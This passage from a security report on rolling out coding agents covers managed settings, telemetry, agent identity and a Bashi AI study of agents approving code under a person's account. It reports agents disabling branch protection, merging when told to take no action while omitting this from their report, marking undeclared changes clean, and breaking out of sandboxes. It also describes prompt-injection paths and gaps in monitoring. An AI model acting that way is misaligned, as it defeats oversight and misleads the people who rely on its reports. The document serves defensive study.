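| Approval mode | `allowed_approval_policies` and `allowed_approvals_reviewers` | `disableBypassPermissionsMode` and `disableAutoMode` |

The login settings matter because a developer who signs in with a personal account won't receive the company's downloaded settings.

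Network limits need to cover shell commands as well as the agent's built-in web tool. Anthropic's *Set up Claude Code for your organization* warns that shell commands can still contact any site when the web tool is denied, unless the sandbox limits them too.

If a company gives Codex an empty list of approved MCP servers, Codex disables every server, but if the company turns on Claude Code's lock without providing a list, Claude Code loads every server that the company hasn't specifically denied. Codex checks each server's command or web address as well as its name, so it won't load a different program that uses an approved name.

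### How a policy can fail to apply

By default, Claude Code uses the highest-priority source that contains any policy and ignores most settings from the others. If a company keeps its permission rules in device management and someone later saves one unrelated setting in Anthropic's web console, Claude Code takes its policy from the console and drops the permission rules without warning. A few settings, including the lock on network destinations, still apply from any source an administrator controls. Companies can have Claude Code combine all the sources, but Anthropic recommends this only if administrators control every source.

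A policy may also not apply to some kinds of session. Cloud sessions on Anthropic's servers don't read a laptop's device policy, and Cowork sessions don't download the settings that administrators write for Claude Code in the web console. Build jobs often use an API key from Anthropic's developer console, which belongs to a separate organisation, so the company's main policy doesn't apply to them. Sessions that use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud don't download settings from Anthropic. Most companies will therefore need both a downloaded policy and one installed on their machines.

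On a first launch, Claude Code may start before the company's policy has downloaded, and it continues without the policy if the download fails. Later launches use a saved copy. The `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` setting makes Claude Code exit if it can't fetch the current policy, so nobody can start it during an outage.

Typing errors in settings are less dangerous in recent versions of Claude Code, which usually applies the strictest value when it can't read a restrictive setting. If it can't read a list of denied actions, it also withholds the permissions set alongside that list. The main exception is `failIfUnavailable`. Claude Code ignores an invalid value there so that one mistake can't stop every developer in the company from working, but commands can then run without a sandbox on machines where the sandbox can't start.

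Central control also creates a risk, because an administrator can deliver settings that run commands on every developer's machine. Claude Code therefore asks developers to approve certain downloaded settings, such as hooks, and exits if they refuse. Anthropic notes that unattended runs and some editor sessions can't ask for approval, so they apply the settings for that run anyway. The company's best protection is to give few people access to the console and to review its audit log, which identifies the account and device behind each change.

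Anthropic calls server-managed settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a laptop the company doesn't manage, a developer can bypass them without administrator rights. A policy installed through device management is harder to change, though a developer with administrator rights can still edit it, and the edit lasts until the management software restores the policy. Managed settings also don't apply if a developer switches to a different tool. They help keep agents and cooperative developers within agreed limits, but a key that can delete the production database can still delete it when someone uses the key from another program.

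A developer can run `/status` on a single machine to see which policy source Claude Code chose and any it skipped. For a whole company, Claude Code can send a record of the policy each session loaded. If the administrator turns on an extra option, the record includes a digest, a short code calculated from the settings. Machines with the same digest run the same policy, so a security team can look for machines whose digest differs.

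### OpenAI's own deployment

OpenAI requires its staff to run Codex in `read-only` or `workspace-write` mode. When Codex needs to go beyond the sandbox, Auto-review checks the request first. Rules let some routine commands run outside the sandbox without approval, including those that only view proposed code changes.

The network policy lets Codex contact expected destinations, such as OpenAI's own domains and Microsoft's login service, and blocks others, such as the text-sharing site Pastebin. Any unfamiliar domain needs approval. Web searches return pages from OpenAI's cache rather than live pages from the internet.

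Staff must log in through ChatGPT and use OpenAI's enterprise workspace. Codex stores their credentials, including those for its MCP servers, in the operating system's keychain. Logging in this way also records their Codex activity in the company's compliance logs, which leave out sessions that use an API key.

The example configuration makes a shared `development` folder writable, so an agent fixing one project could change every other project in that folder. The network rules also allow every address under `openai.com`. Cowork's leak went through its vendor's own approved domain, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it checks which account Codex uses there.

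In the published excerpts, only the limits on the sandbox, web search and network are requirements. The settings for login, logging and Auto-review are in Codex's ordinary configuration file. OpenAI says it combines several kinds of central configuration, but it doesn't say how it locks these settings. A company that copied the excerpts might leave its developers free to change those settings.

If an OpenAI developer asks Codex to fix a failing test and the test tries to contact an unfamiliar host, Codex can log the developer's request, the command and its output, the approval decision, and whether the network proxy allowed the connection. OpenAI also uses these logs to see which MCP servers its staff use and how often the network limits interrupt them, so it can adjust the policy.

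### From an alert to a human reviewer

Companies usually run endpoint security software, which monitors laptops and other devices for suspicious activity. It can report that a program started, changed a file or tried to connect to a server, but it can't easily determine whether a developer asked for the action.

Suppose endpoint software at OpenAI reports that a command started by Codex has read a folder of cloud credentials. OpenAI's triage agent, an AI agent that investigates security alerts, retrieves the matching Codex logs. It examines the developer's original request, the tool calls, the approval decisions, the results and any relevant network decision.

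In one case, the logs might show that the developer had asked Codex to find out why a cloud login was failing, that someone approved the command, and that Codex made no network connection afterwards. In another, they might show that the developer had asked Codex only to correct a spelling mistake, and that the network proxy then blocked a connection to an unknown server. The endpoint alert would be the same in both cases, but the second is far more worrying.

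The triage agent passes its analysis to OpenAI's security team. A human reviewer then judges whether the coding agent behaved as expected, made a harmless mistake or did something that needs escalation.

OpenAI gives no figures for how many alerts this process handles or how often the triage agent gets them wrong. The triage agent reads tool results, which may contain an attacker's hidden instructions, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it protects the agent from them. Human review helps, but if those instructions mislead the agent, a reviewer who reads only its summary could be misled too.

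Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, monitors Claude Code in a similar way. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* describes how Elastic's security team matches Claude Code's logs with endpoint records by time and machine. The logs show which command the agent ran, and the endpoint records show which programs that command started, which files it wrote and where it connected. Each log entry also has a session identifier and a sequence number, so an investigator can reconstruct the whole session.

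Niemi writes that the developer's prompt shows why the agent ran a command. This is true when the agent is following the developer's request, but in a prompt injection the instruction comes from a file or web page the agent read. Claude Code's standard events don't include file contents, so an investigator may see a harmless request followed by a harmful command, with no record of what caused it. A company can record tool output through a separate tracing feature, still in beta, but this also stores copies of whatever the agent read.

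### What the logs contain

Both products can send their records through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about what software is doing. The records go to a collector the company chooses, and often on to a SIEM (security information and event management) system, where security teams search logs from many sources and set up alerts. Anthropic leaves it to that system to detect suspicious patterns.

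Vendors also keep compliance logs on their own servers for customers to export. OpenAI added Codex usage to its compliance logs in December 2025. OpenAI's logs are immutable files that become available within minutes.

| Log | What it contains at first | What a company can add |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code through OpenTelemetry | Nothing until someone turns it on, then prompt lengths, tool names, outcomes and approval decisions | Prompts, responses, commands and tool output |
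| Codex through OpenTelemetry | Nothing until someone turns it on, then tool calls, approval decisions and results, with prompts hidden | Prompts |
| Codex compliance logs | Prompts, responses, users, times and models, for ChatGPT logins only | Its own copies, because OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days |
| Cowork through OpenTelemetry | Prompts and tool details, once an administrator sets a destination | Links to other security records |

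The 30-day limit on compliance logs in OpenAI's *Governance* is short for a security investigation. A company that discovers a leak two months after it happened will have no compliance logs from the time of the leak unless it exported them.

Anthropic's compliance logs can't replace Claude Code's telemetry. Classmethod's *I thought about how to determine organizational settings for Claude Enterprise* points out that the logs don't record every tool call, local file access or command. They do cover logins, permission changes and use of Claude's website, which the telemetry leaves out.

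Administrators can also fix the address to which Claude Code sends its telemetry, although in older versions a developer's own settings could still redirect part of it. Even with the address fixed, a developer or a project's settings file can turn off a type of record unless the company locks that choice separately.

Codex can log each network connection that its proxy allows or denies. For Claude Code, Anthropic suggests that companies with stricter needs run their own proxy, which can log every request the sandboxed commands make.

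### The cost of storing prompts

Developers' prompts include things like customer records, unreleased plans and passwords pasted in by mistake. Anthropic says Claude Code's telemetry includes the developer's email address when they sign in with a Claude account. A company that turns on prompt logging therefore has a searchable record of what each employee asked the agent to do.

Commands can be just as sensitive. The passwords that Apiiro found in saved approvals came from commands, and a company that logs full commands copies any passwords in them into its log system. An attacker who got into that system could collect secrets from every developer at once.

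OpenAI advises customers to keep prompt logging off unless their policy explicitly allows them to store prompts, but it turned prompt logging on for its own staff. This makes sense because its triage agent compares what the developer asked for with what Codex did. Customers who follow the advice protect their employees' privacy but lose the kind of evidence that distinguished the two credential alerts above.

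Codex's compliance logs include prompts from anyone who signs in through ChatGPT, even when prompts are turned off in OpenTelemetry. Cowork's telemetry also includes prompts by default.

A company can store some of this data and remove the rest. For instance, it could keep tool names, approval decisions and network decisions for everyone, but let only a few investigators see prompts, for a short time. The filters need testing because recent versions of Claude Code put the same prompt text in two fields, and a filter that removes only one still lets the prompt through. Turning on prompt logging in Claude Code also turns on response logging, unless the administrator has set that separately.

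### What security staff can't see

Stronger isolation can make an agent harder to monitor. While evaluating Cowork, companies' security teams asked Anthropic why their endpoint software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. The virtual machine registers as a single program, so the software can't inspect the commands running inside it or alert anyone if one of them reads a sensitive file.

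Anthropic responded in May by letting administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards. It admitted that this "is not the same as live monitoring". If an agent sends out customer data at noon and an administrator fetches the log at five, the company can use the log to investigate the leak but not to stop it.

Companies have since been able to send Cowork's telemetry to their own collector, as Elastic does. This gives security staff a regular supply of events, but because the events come from the agent's software, they don't replace an independent record of every program and file inside the virtual machine. Niemi warns that the export fails silently if the company hasn't added the collector to Cowork's egress allowlist.

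Windows developers who use WSL2 to get Claude Code's sandbox can have the same problem, because WSL2 also runs in a virtual machine. Anthropic says endpoint software on Windows can't monitor activity inside that virtual machine. A company that adopts WSL2 for the sandbox may therefore lose some monitoring. Claude Code still sends its own telemetry, and some security vendors may offer a Linux version of their software that runs inside WSL2.

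A leak may not be apparent even from complete logs if the agent uses access it is supposed to have. For example, an instruction planted in a bug report might cause an agent to copy confidential code into a document-sharing service the company has approved. The service accepts the agent's login, the proxy allows the connection, and the log records a successful request. Anthropic writes that after such an attack there is "no after-the-fact signal to find".

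That claim is slightly too strong for a company that keeps detailed logs, because a reviewer could notice that the developer asked for a bug fix and the agent uploaded a large amount of code. But someone has to read the logs, and a permitted upload may not trigger an alert. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, although this slows the agent down and doesn't catch everything.

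### Gusto and Garner Health

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how two companies combined some of these controls. Anthropic published it in August to promote auto mode, and the article gives no figures for security incidents before or after the change.

Gusto sends its agents' MCP traffic through a proxy that inspects prompts and controls which tools the agents can use. The agents therefore have narrow permissions before auto mode evaluates an action. An extra control on MCP traffic is sensible because Claude Code's command sandbox doesn't cover local MCP servers.

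Chad Kunsman, who works on Gusto's cloud systems, switches auto mode off for work on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. This depends on the engineer remembering to switch auto mode off. A company could give everyone the same protection with managed ask rules that require a prompt for commands that change production.

Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees in February 2026 and connected it to systems that hold customer and business data. Evan Magnussen, who manages its platform engineering, said letting everyone build their own workflows without telemetry would be "very dangerous". The company collects telemetry and gives its engineers a standard set of steps for the agent to follow, from researching a task to writing the code. These steps should make the logs easier to interpret, since a session that departs from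 them stands out.

Magnussen also configured auto mode not to approve actions that contact other people, such as sending an email or a Slack message. He said he didn't want Claude to act on his behalf when he was communicating with somebody else.

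## Agents acting under people's accounts (autumn 2026)

Many companies require a second person to approve a change to their software before it goes live. This is a form of separation of duties, the principle that nobody should be able to complete a sensitive action alone. A mistake or fraud then has to get past both the author and the reviewer. An auditor who arrives months later has to rely on the record of that review.

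A GitHub approval records the account, the exact revision of the code, the decision and the time. That is good evidence of a second person's review only if each account represents a person. If one developer's agent writes a change and a colleague's agent reviews and approves it through the colleague's account, GitHub's record looks the same as if the colleague had read the code and approved it.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), by the technical lead of Bashi AI, reports how often agents gave such approvals at the company. Bashi AI, a London startup with an engineering team of three, makes software that helps credit funds analyse borrowers' confidential documents. Clients wanted to know how it protected those documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines a company's controls. SOC 2 expects a company to authorise, test and approve its changes in a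 controlled way. It doesn't require review by a second person, but Bashi AI chose to offer such reviews as its evidence.

### How Bashi AI approved its changes

Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. Some wrote code, one reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another merged the approved changes. No agent had its own account. Manji's sessions all used Manji's GitHub account, which could also change the approval rule, and the two engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts.

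The rule covered `main`, the branch that holds the company's current code, and `production`, the branch it deploys from. Each change needed an approval from an account other than the author's and a passing run of a required test. GitHub enforced both conditions through branch protection, settings that limit what people can do to a branch. By design, the rule did not cover the working branches where agents built their changes.

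Bashi AI introduced the rule in steps. Until 27 September 2026, administrators could merge without approval, and most merges went through that way. The team then worked under the rule for five days, with some exceptions. From 3 October, enforcement stayed on.

### What the transcripts added to GitHub's records

Manji collected GitHub's records of all 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October. To identify agents' actions, Manji searched about 2,240 saved session transcripts for commands that approve or merge a pull request, and matched each command to the GitHub event that followed. The event had to come within ten minutes, or within four hours if the command started a script that waits for tests. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so Manji could match actions only from 14 September onwards.

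A hand check found no errors among 15 approval matches and one error among 15 merge matches. Samples this small could easily miss an error rate of one in ten. Still, the approval result is to be expected, because Manji had set up a session to submit approvals.

Manji links 657 of the 786 pull requests (84%) to agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. The others came from Manji's account without a marker. Surviving transcripts show that an agent opened nearly all of the unmarked pull requests they cover.

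From 28 September, an agent submitted all 86 of the approvals made from Manji's account on colleagues' pull requests. From 3 October, the company merged 263 changes into `main`, excluding automatic updates to outside packages, and all of them had the required approval. For 192 changes, the approval came from an engineer's account. For the other 71 (27%), the only valid approval was one an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Markers showed that an agent had also worked on 57 of those 71 changes.

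Manji decided some of the 71 merges and had a session pass those decisions on, and left others to sessions told to review the code critically. Manji kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now separate them.

The 192 engineers' approvals cannot all count as independent human reviews either. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, and one engineer reported using agents to read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then checking their findings and deciding what to post. The 27% therefore measures how often evidence of a human decision was missing, and the share of changes that no person judged could be higher or lower.

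By 16 October, 43 of the 71 merges had reached production, where Manji expects an auditor to look. An auditor would probably read those merges as approvals by the technical lead.

### Checking each merge again

GitHub's settings show the current rule, but not whether it applied to a merge three weeks ago. Manji therefore wrote a check that uses each pull request's records and doesn't assume that GitHub enforced anything.

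The check requires that someone other than the author approved the final revision of the pull request before the merge. The approval must be that reviewer's latest and must still be valid. The required test must also have passed on that revision before the merge. If several runs started before the merge, the latest one counts.

Two merges from 14 October show how this works. Agents had redesigned the product's screens in a stack of eight pull requests, each based on the branch of the one below. The lowest, number 1337, was based on `main`. An engineer approved all eight between 17:05 and 17:15. An agent then merged the upper seven in 58 seconds, working from the top down and merging each into the branch below it.

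| | Pull request 1337 | Pull request 1344 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged into | `main` | A working branch |
| Approval of the final revision | 17:51:59 | None, because the approval named an earlier revision |
| Test on the final revision | Ran from 18:06:05 to 18:06:30 and passed | Started at 17:27:29 and passed |
| Merged at | 18:06:44 | 17:16:56 |
| Result of the check | Pass | Fail |

The agent merged number 1345 into 1344 nine seconds before merging 1344. This changed the code in 1344 after the engineer had approved it. Tests on the new revision began more than ten minutes after the merge, and they passed.

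The code in pull request 1337 changed in the same way, but because it was going into `main`, GitHub cancelled the old approval and blocked the merge until the engineer approved the new revision and the test passed.

Five more merges in the stack failed for the same reasons as 1344. None of the six broke Bashi AI's rule, because they went into working branches and the combined change passed the check before it was merged into `main`. GitHub attributes all seven merges to Manji, although an agent planned and ran them. It is unclear how closely the engineer read the combined change, which covered 1,325 lines in 56 files.

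### Where the rule was off or did not reach

The results for the whole study, again without the automatic package updates, depend heavily on the date and the branch.

| Period and destination | Merges that passed the check |
|---|---|
| Until 27 September, all branches | 103 of 391 |
| 28 September to 2 October, all branches | 41 of 59 |
| From 3 October, into `main` | 263 of 263 |
| From 3 October, into other branches | 4 of 10 |

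Most of the early failures came from missing approvals. They predate the rule, so they say little about how well it worked.

Between 28 September and 2 October, when the rule was already in force, 18 merges failed the check. Fourteen of them received an approval later and four never did. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. From 30 September, during a security repair the company had logged as an emergency, scripts switched off enforcement for administrators before each merge and switched it back on afterwards.

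Manji describes the merges into protected branches as deliberate exceptions, so they are not evidence that agents secretly evaded a rule. But the shared account let an agent that could approve a change also turn off the requirement for approval. Agent sessions made every change to branch protection that Manji found in the transcripts.

On 1 October, with enforcement off, the merge script was the only remaining safeguard. It checked a summary of the pull request's status instead of the required test's result, and recorded four merges as having passed. Three had failed the test, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. The test depended on the date and was also failing on `main` that day, so the four changes may have been harmless. Manji corrected the script to check the required test's result.

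Written instructions were an even weaker limit. On 19 August, an agent that Manji had told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. The agent's report didn't mention the merges, so the team discovered them through a routine query. Between 21 September and 8 October, sessions at Bashi AI accumulated 45 written corrections for later sessions to follow, and 35 of them had no enforcement beyond the text itself.

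### How far one startup's experience goes

The study covers three people and one repository, with only two weeks of full enforcement, so its 27% figure can't be used to estimate how common the practice is elsewhere. A company where each developer runs one agent and reads every pull request might have no such approvals.

Manji also had a stake in nearly every part of the study, having directed the agents, administered the repository, chosen which incidents to record and written the paper, with Claude's help on the analysis and the text. The engineers who answered the survey report to Manji, which may have softened their criticism. GitHub's full audit log wasn't available on the company's plan, so the record of when enforcement was off comes from transcripts and from a change log that agents helped to write. No auditor has assessed the evidence, and Manji can't release the transcripts because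 of client confidentiality, although the scripts for the check are due to be published.

On the other hand, the main finding embarrasses the company and its lead, so there is little reason to suspect that Manji exaggerated it. The approval counts come from GitHub's records. A company of any size will have the same gap in its records if its agents approve code through people's accounts.

It is unclear how much a human approval was worth in the first place. Manji cites a study by Duma and colleagues, which found that most of the AI-generated pull requests it examined received no human review. Manji also cites Monperrus, who argues that inspection by agents will replace human code review. Both Bashi AI engineers said their reviews helped when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data, but added little when they only read the code. A company could reasonably let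 agents approve routine changes, but it would have to tell its auditor, and the records at Bashi AI did not disclose that agents were approving changes.

Even when a human makes the decision, the record can omit an essential part of it. On 16 October, one of the engineers approved two pull requests on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes went into `main` without the fix. Manji concludes that reviewers should put such conditions in a request for changes, which blocks the merge.

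### An extension of the user, or a separate party

In May, Anthropic asked whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user and inherit the user's permissions. It thought the answer might be a blend of the two.

Treating the agent as an extension of its user is the simpler choice, and it is how a coding agent on a laptop normally works. Nobody has to create an account for the agent or decide what it may do, and it can't reach anything its user can't. If a company instead gives one agent account access to every repository, a junior developer might use the agent to read code they aren't allowed to open.

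*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system that operates it. It compares giving an agent a person's login to sharing a password, which security staff have warned against for decades.

The strongest argument for giving agents a separate identity is attribution, meaning the ability to tell who did what. When an agent uses a developer's account, the service's log lists the developer whether the developer or the agent acted, and the company needs the agent's own logs to tell the two apart. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, which is proof of an action strong enough that the person responsible can't credibly deny it. A developer who deleted a database could blame the agent, and one whose agent deleted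 it would struggle to prove that. A separate account makes clear when an agent acted, but if fifty developers' agents share that account, the log still doesn't show whose agent it was, which is why it matters that each agent is tied to a particular user.

If an agent has its own account, a company can revoke its access without interrupting anyone else. If it uses a developer's main login, shutting it out also shuts out the developer and any other agents using that login. But a revocable session token, like Cowork's, gives an agent that acts for its user much the same benefit as a separate account. Somebody also has to close separate accounts when their owner leaves the company, whereas an agent that depends on the owner's account should lose access when the owner does.

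Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that inherits its user's permissions starts with far more than that, particularly if the user is senior. Manji needed to administer branch protection, so every session under Manji's account could too. An agent's own account could be limited to pushing code. Keeping access that narrow takes continuing work because accounts tend to gain permissions over time, and NIST notes that adopting newer access systems doesn't automatically prevent this.

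### Why a separate account is not enough

Giving agents separate accounts would not by itself have fixed the approvals at Bashi AI. On GitHub, the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it review them, so an agent's approval could still satisfy the rule and allow the merge. But the record would show that the approval came from an agent.

Manji therefore proposes that only people's approvals should count. GitHub lets a company list the owners of its code and require one of them to approve each change. If the list contains only people, agents can still comment and review, but their approvals don't meet the requirement. Only people should be able to change branch protection. The people on the list must also approve through a login that no agent can use, or an agent could still approve changes under a person's account.

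Since September, GitHub has allowed its Copilot reviewer to submit approvals that count towards the required number. These approvals appear under Copilot's name, so an auditor can tell who gave them, but a company that wants a person to approve each change has to check that its settings still require human approval.

Asking the agent to record who made each decision is a poor substitute. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied a Claude Code workflow in which one agent assigned the tasks, then checked for changes to files that the tasks didn't cover. It was supposed to stop if it found any, but it reported such changes in 11 of 247 checks and stopped in only four of those cases. Most of the 11 came from the researchers' own requests or from other software, so the failure to stop may have done no damage. Abdo and Brom also found other undeclared changes that the agent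 had recorded as clean, which is more worrying for an auditor.

A login reserved for people doesn't prevent approval fatigue either, which NIST says undermines the accountability that a person's approval is meant to provide.

Most of Manji's proposals are untested. Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using the lead's account. Manji planned to give them their own identity before the audit and to tell the auditor about the approvals the agents had submitted. Manji cites another software project, athanor, which moved its agent to a separate GitHub identity in October after finding the same problem.

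### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is working on guidance for companies that face these choices. Its paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST (2026) took comments on the paper until 2 April, and asked in particular how companies should identify agents, authorise and audit their actions, and limit prompt injection. According to Identiverse's conference session notice, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

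The August blog post grew out of those comments. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October.

In November, the project was still at an early stage. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". (SI, or "Super Intelligence", is the US government's new term for AI.) The centre has published a summary of the responses and now accepts feedback with no deadline. It has yet to produce a draft project description, and according to the page, it may build a working demonstration or publish something else.

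A company that wants to give its agents identities can start with existing standards. NIST recommends OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE, which gives each running program its own verifiable identity, and says companies can already issue narrowly limited tokens. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, was more cautious in its March comments to NIST, writing that people expect fine-grained results from access systems that are still maturing.

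Coding agents on laptops are among the harder cases. NIST acknowledges that many developers prefer to work locally, but says this makes it hard to keep a central register of agents. It expects local agents to remain in use and advises companies to restrict what these agents can reach.

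## What a security review asks before a rollout (late 2026)

Before a company gives coding agents to all its developers, its CISO needs answers to eight questions. Which agents do people already use? Where do they run? What can they read, change and contact? Which keys can they use? Which actions need a person's approval? What do the logs record? How can the company revoke an agent's access? How can the company undo any damage an agent does?

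The order of the questions matters because each answer limits the next. For example, a company can't list the keys an agent can use until it knows which machine the agent runs on. A vendor can describe how its product behaves with given settings, but the company has to find out which settings its machines use.

### What published guidance requires

Six government agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate and the American cyber security agency CISA, wrote the most detailed guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. They advise using agents only for low-risk tasks. They also recommend a phased rollout, in which agents get more access and autonomy as evaluations justify it and lose some after failures. The guidance contains only recommendations and covers agents of every kind, so a security team has to work out how each one applies to coding agents.

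The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), another of the six, has published its own advice. It says an agent whose actions a company can't understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment", as quoted in Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*. On 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions, the NCSC added interim advice on sandboxing, human oversight and access. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

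ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements only for organisations that choose to follow it. To be certified, an organisation must show an outside auditor that it has a working system for managing AI, which includes assessing risks, deciding how to treat them, assigning responsibility and checking the results. The standard doesn't prescribe a sandbox or a particular limit on a coding agent's keys. A vendor's certificate covers the vendor's own management system, so it doesn't show whether a customer's laptops are secure.

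OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications that use agents, including the misuse of tools and the abuse of identities and privileges. The list is voluntary too. The six agencies recommend OWASP's work for threat modelling (working out in advance how somebody could attack or misuse a system), but warn that existing lists may miss some attacks specific to agents.

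### Finding the agents and testing where they run

The six agencies recommend that the company keep a register of approved agents and regularly compare it with the agents that are running. Any agent or key missing from the register should get no access.

A vendor's administration page lists only people who log in through the company's account, so it misses personal accounts and other vendors' tools. A security team can get a fuller list of the coding agents in use by comparing that page with the programs its endpoint software finds on laptops and with network records of connections to model providers. The team also needs to search build machines this way.

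Reviewers next check whether each agent actually runs inside the boundary the company chose. Two cases from July 2026 show why a description of that boundary isn't enough. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and accessed the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the company then searched its own test records and found three break-ins by Claude models.

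Those models were taking hacking tests, so the cases don't show how often an agent fixing a bug would escape. But Anthropic found its three incidents only by going back through old transcripts. A company can look for such gaps earlier by running, in each environment, a harmless program that tries to read a forbidden file and contact a forbidden host. It should repeat the test after updates. A vendor can run similar tests on its own cloud service, but it can't tell whether the sandbox started on a particular customer's laptop.

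### What the agent can reach, and with which keys

The agencies recommend limiting access to the exact resources, operations and times a task needs. They also warn against checking permission only when an agent starts, since an attacker could exploit an outdated approval.

A useful answer lists the sandbox's settings as well as the folders an agent can read and change, the hosts it can contact, and the MCP servers it can use, with their versions. The company can test the list by placing a marked dummy file on a machine and checking whether an agent can read it and upload it to a test server. The vendor's documentation gives the defaults but can't cover every exception developers have added.

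The review asks for an inventory of the keys in each environment, with every key's owner, permissions and expiry date. The agencies recommend replacing permanent keys with ones that expire when the job ends, and issuing keys for high-impact actions only when they are needed. Heaton advises keeping production credentials in a secrets manager and putting only development credentials on laptops. Even if a vendor stores its own login safely, that doesn't protect a database password that a developer has left in the project folder.

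An inventory based on what people remember will probably be incomplete. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the database using a key from a file unrelated to its task. The security team should search the machines for keys and compare the results with the inventory.

### Which actions need a person

The six agencies say that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when human approval is needed. They recommend requiring it for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as system resets, network egress and the deletion of critical records. They also want a person to review any request to delete logs.

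Taken literally, the advice to require approval for network egress would mean a prompt for every package an agent downloads, which would soon cause approval fatigue. An egress allowlist seems a reasonable way to follow the advice, because a person approves each destination once.

Approval by a second model is harder to reconcile with it. In October, GitHub released a feature called assisted permissions to all Copilot users in the command-line tool, the app and VS Code. A language model evaluates each request and decides whether to ask the developer, allowing requests that are clearly safe and referring the rest (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands*).

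The agencies suggest using a second agent to compare new tasks with the company's policy, and having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. For high-stakes actions, they want human approval as well. A company can combine automated and human approval by keeping a fixed list of actions that a person must always approve and letting the classifier judge the rest.

The reviewer needs that list as evidence, along with a test of every action on it in the mode developers actually use. An update can change the default mode, as happened when Anthropic made auto mode the default. The classifier's error rate at this company may also differ from the vendor's published rate, because the company's requests may be vaguer than those in the vendor's tests.

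### What the logs record

The six agencies want agents to have no write access to their own logs. They also recommend several independent monitoring systems, so that a company can check an agent's account of its actions against other records. They concede that full logs can be so large and repetitive that important entries are hard to find.

A security team can test its logs by picking a real session from the previous month and asking someone who wasn't involved to reconstruct it. That person should be able to tell what the developer asked for, what the agent did, which controls were triggered and who approved the result. If the only record of an approval is a developer's account name, the company has the same problem as Bashi AI. The vendor can list the events its product can record, but the company has to check that its own systems received and kept them.

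There is little evidence of how many companies could pass such a test. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, the 20% figure for logging or auditing is a share of individual developers, who may not know what their employer logs centrally.

### Stopping an agent and repairing the damage

The NCSC's August advice includes keeping the ability to shut agents down immediately, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). A stop button isn't enough on its own, because it ends the session but doesn't cancel any key the agent has already copied elsewhere.

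A timed drill gives better evidence. The security team stops a running agent, revokes its tokens, removes its network access and confirms that each old credential fails. The team should record how many minutes this took and who was able to do it at night.

The drill should also cover files that an attacker may have left behind. Heaton describes a report by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, on a worm that infected more than 400 JavaScript packages. The worm stole cloud keys and planted hooks that ran it again when a developer opened a project or started an AI coding session. Cancelling the agent's access wouldn't remove those hooks, and colleagues who download the project could get them too.

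The best evidence that a company can recover from damage to its data is a recent restore. The company should know when it last rebuilt a database from a backup, how long that took and how much data was missing. None of the keys the agent can use must give access to the backup. The six agencies advise organisations to put reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. Here, that may mean not letting an agent make any change that nobody has practised undoing.

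Nobody can reverse a leak in the same way, so a company needs to know how quickly it can replace the exposed keys and who has to tell the affected customers. In its earlier guidance, the NCSC asks for response plans that cover agent failures, misuse and loss of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

### Laptops or remote sessions for 500 developers

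A company with 500 developers might have to choose between running agents on the developers' laptops and running them in remote sessions, each in its own virtual machine. The table shows how its answers to the security review would differ.

| Question | Laptops | Remote sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents are in use? | The company has to search 500 machines | The service lists its sessions, but the company still has to search for unapproved local agents |
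| Where do they run? | On machines with different software and settings | On one standard image |
| What can they reach? | Whatever the sandbox permits on the laptop and its network | The repository, approved hosts and any private network the company connects |
| Which keys can they use? | Any readable key on the laptop | Those the company supplies to the session or its proxy |
| What needs a person? | The same actions, with a developer often present | The same actions, often with nobody watching |
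| What do the logs record? | The agent's events and the endpoint software's records | The agent's events and whatever the provider exports |
| How does access end? | Someone stops the agent and cancels each exposed key | Someone ends the session and cancels its tokens |
| How does the company undo damage? | It may have to clean the laptop as well as restore data | It discards the session, but restores outside data in the same way |

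Laptops and standard remote images differ most in how much work they take to check. Suppose the company's policy loads correctly on 98% of 500 developers' laptops. Ten developers then work without it, and the security team has to find them. With a standard remote image, the team can learn much more about all 500 developers' setups from one test, but one mistake in the image affects everybody.

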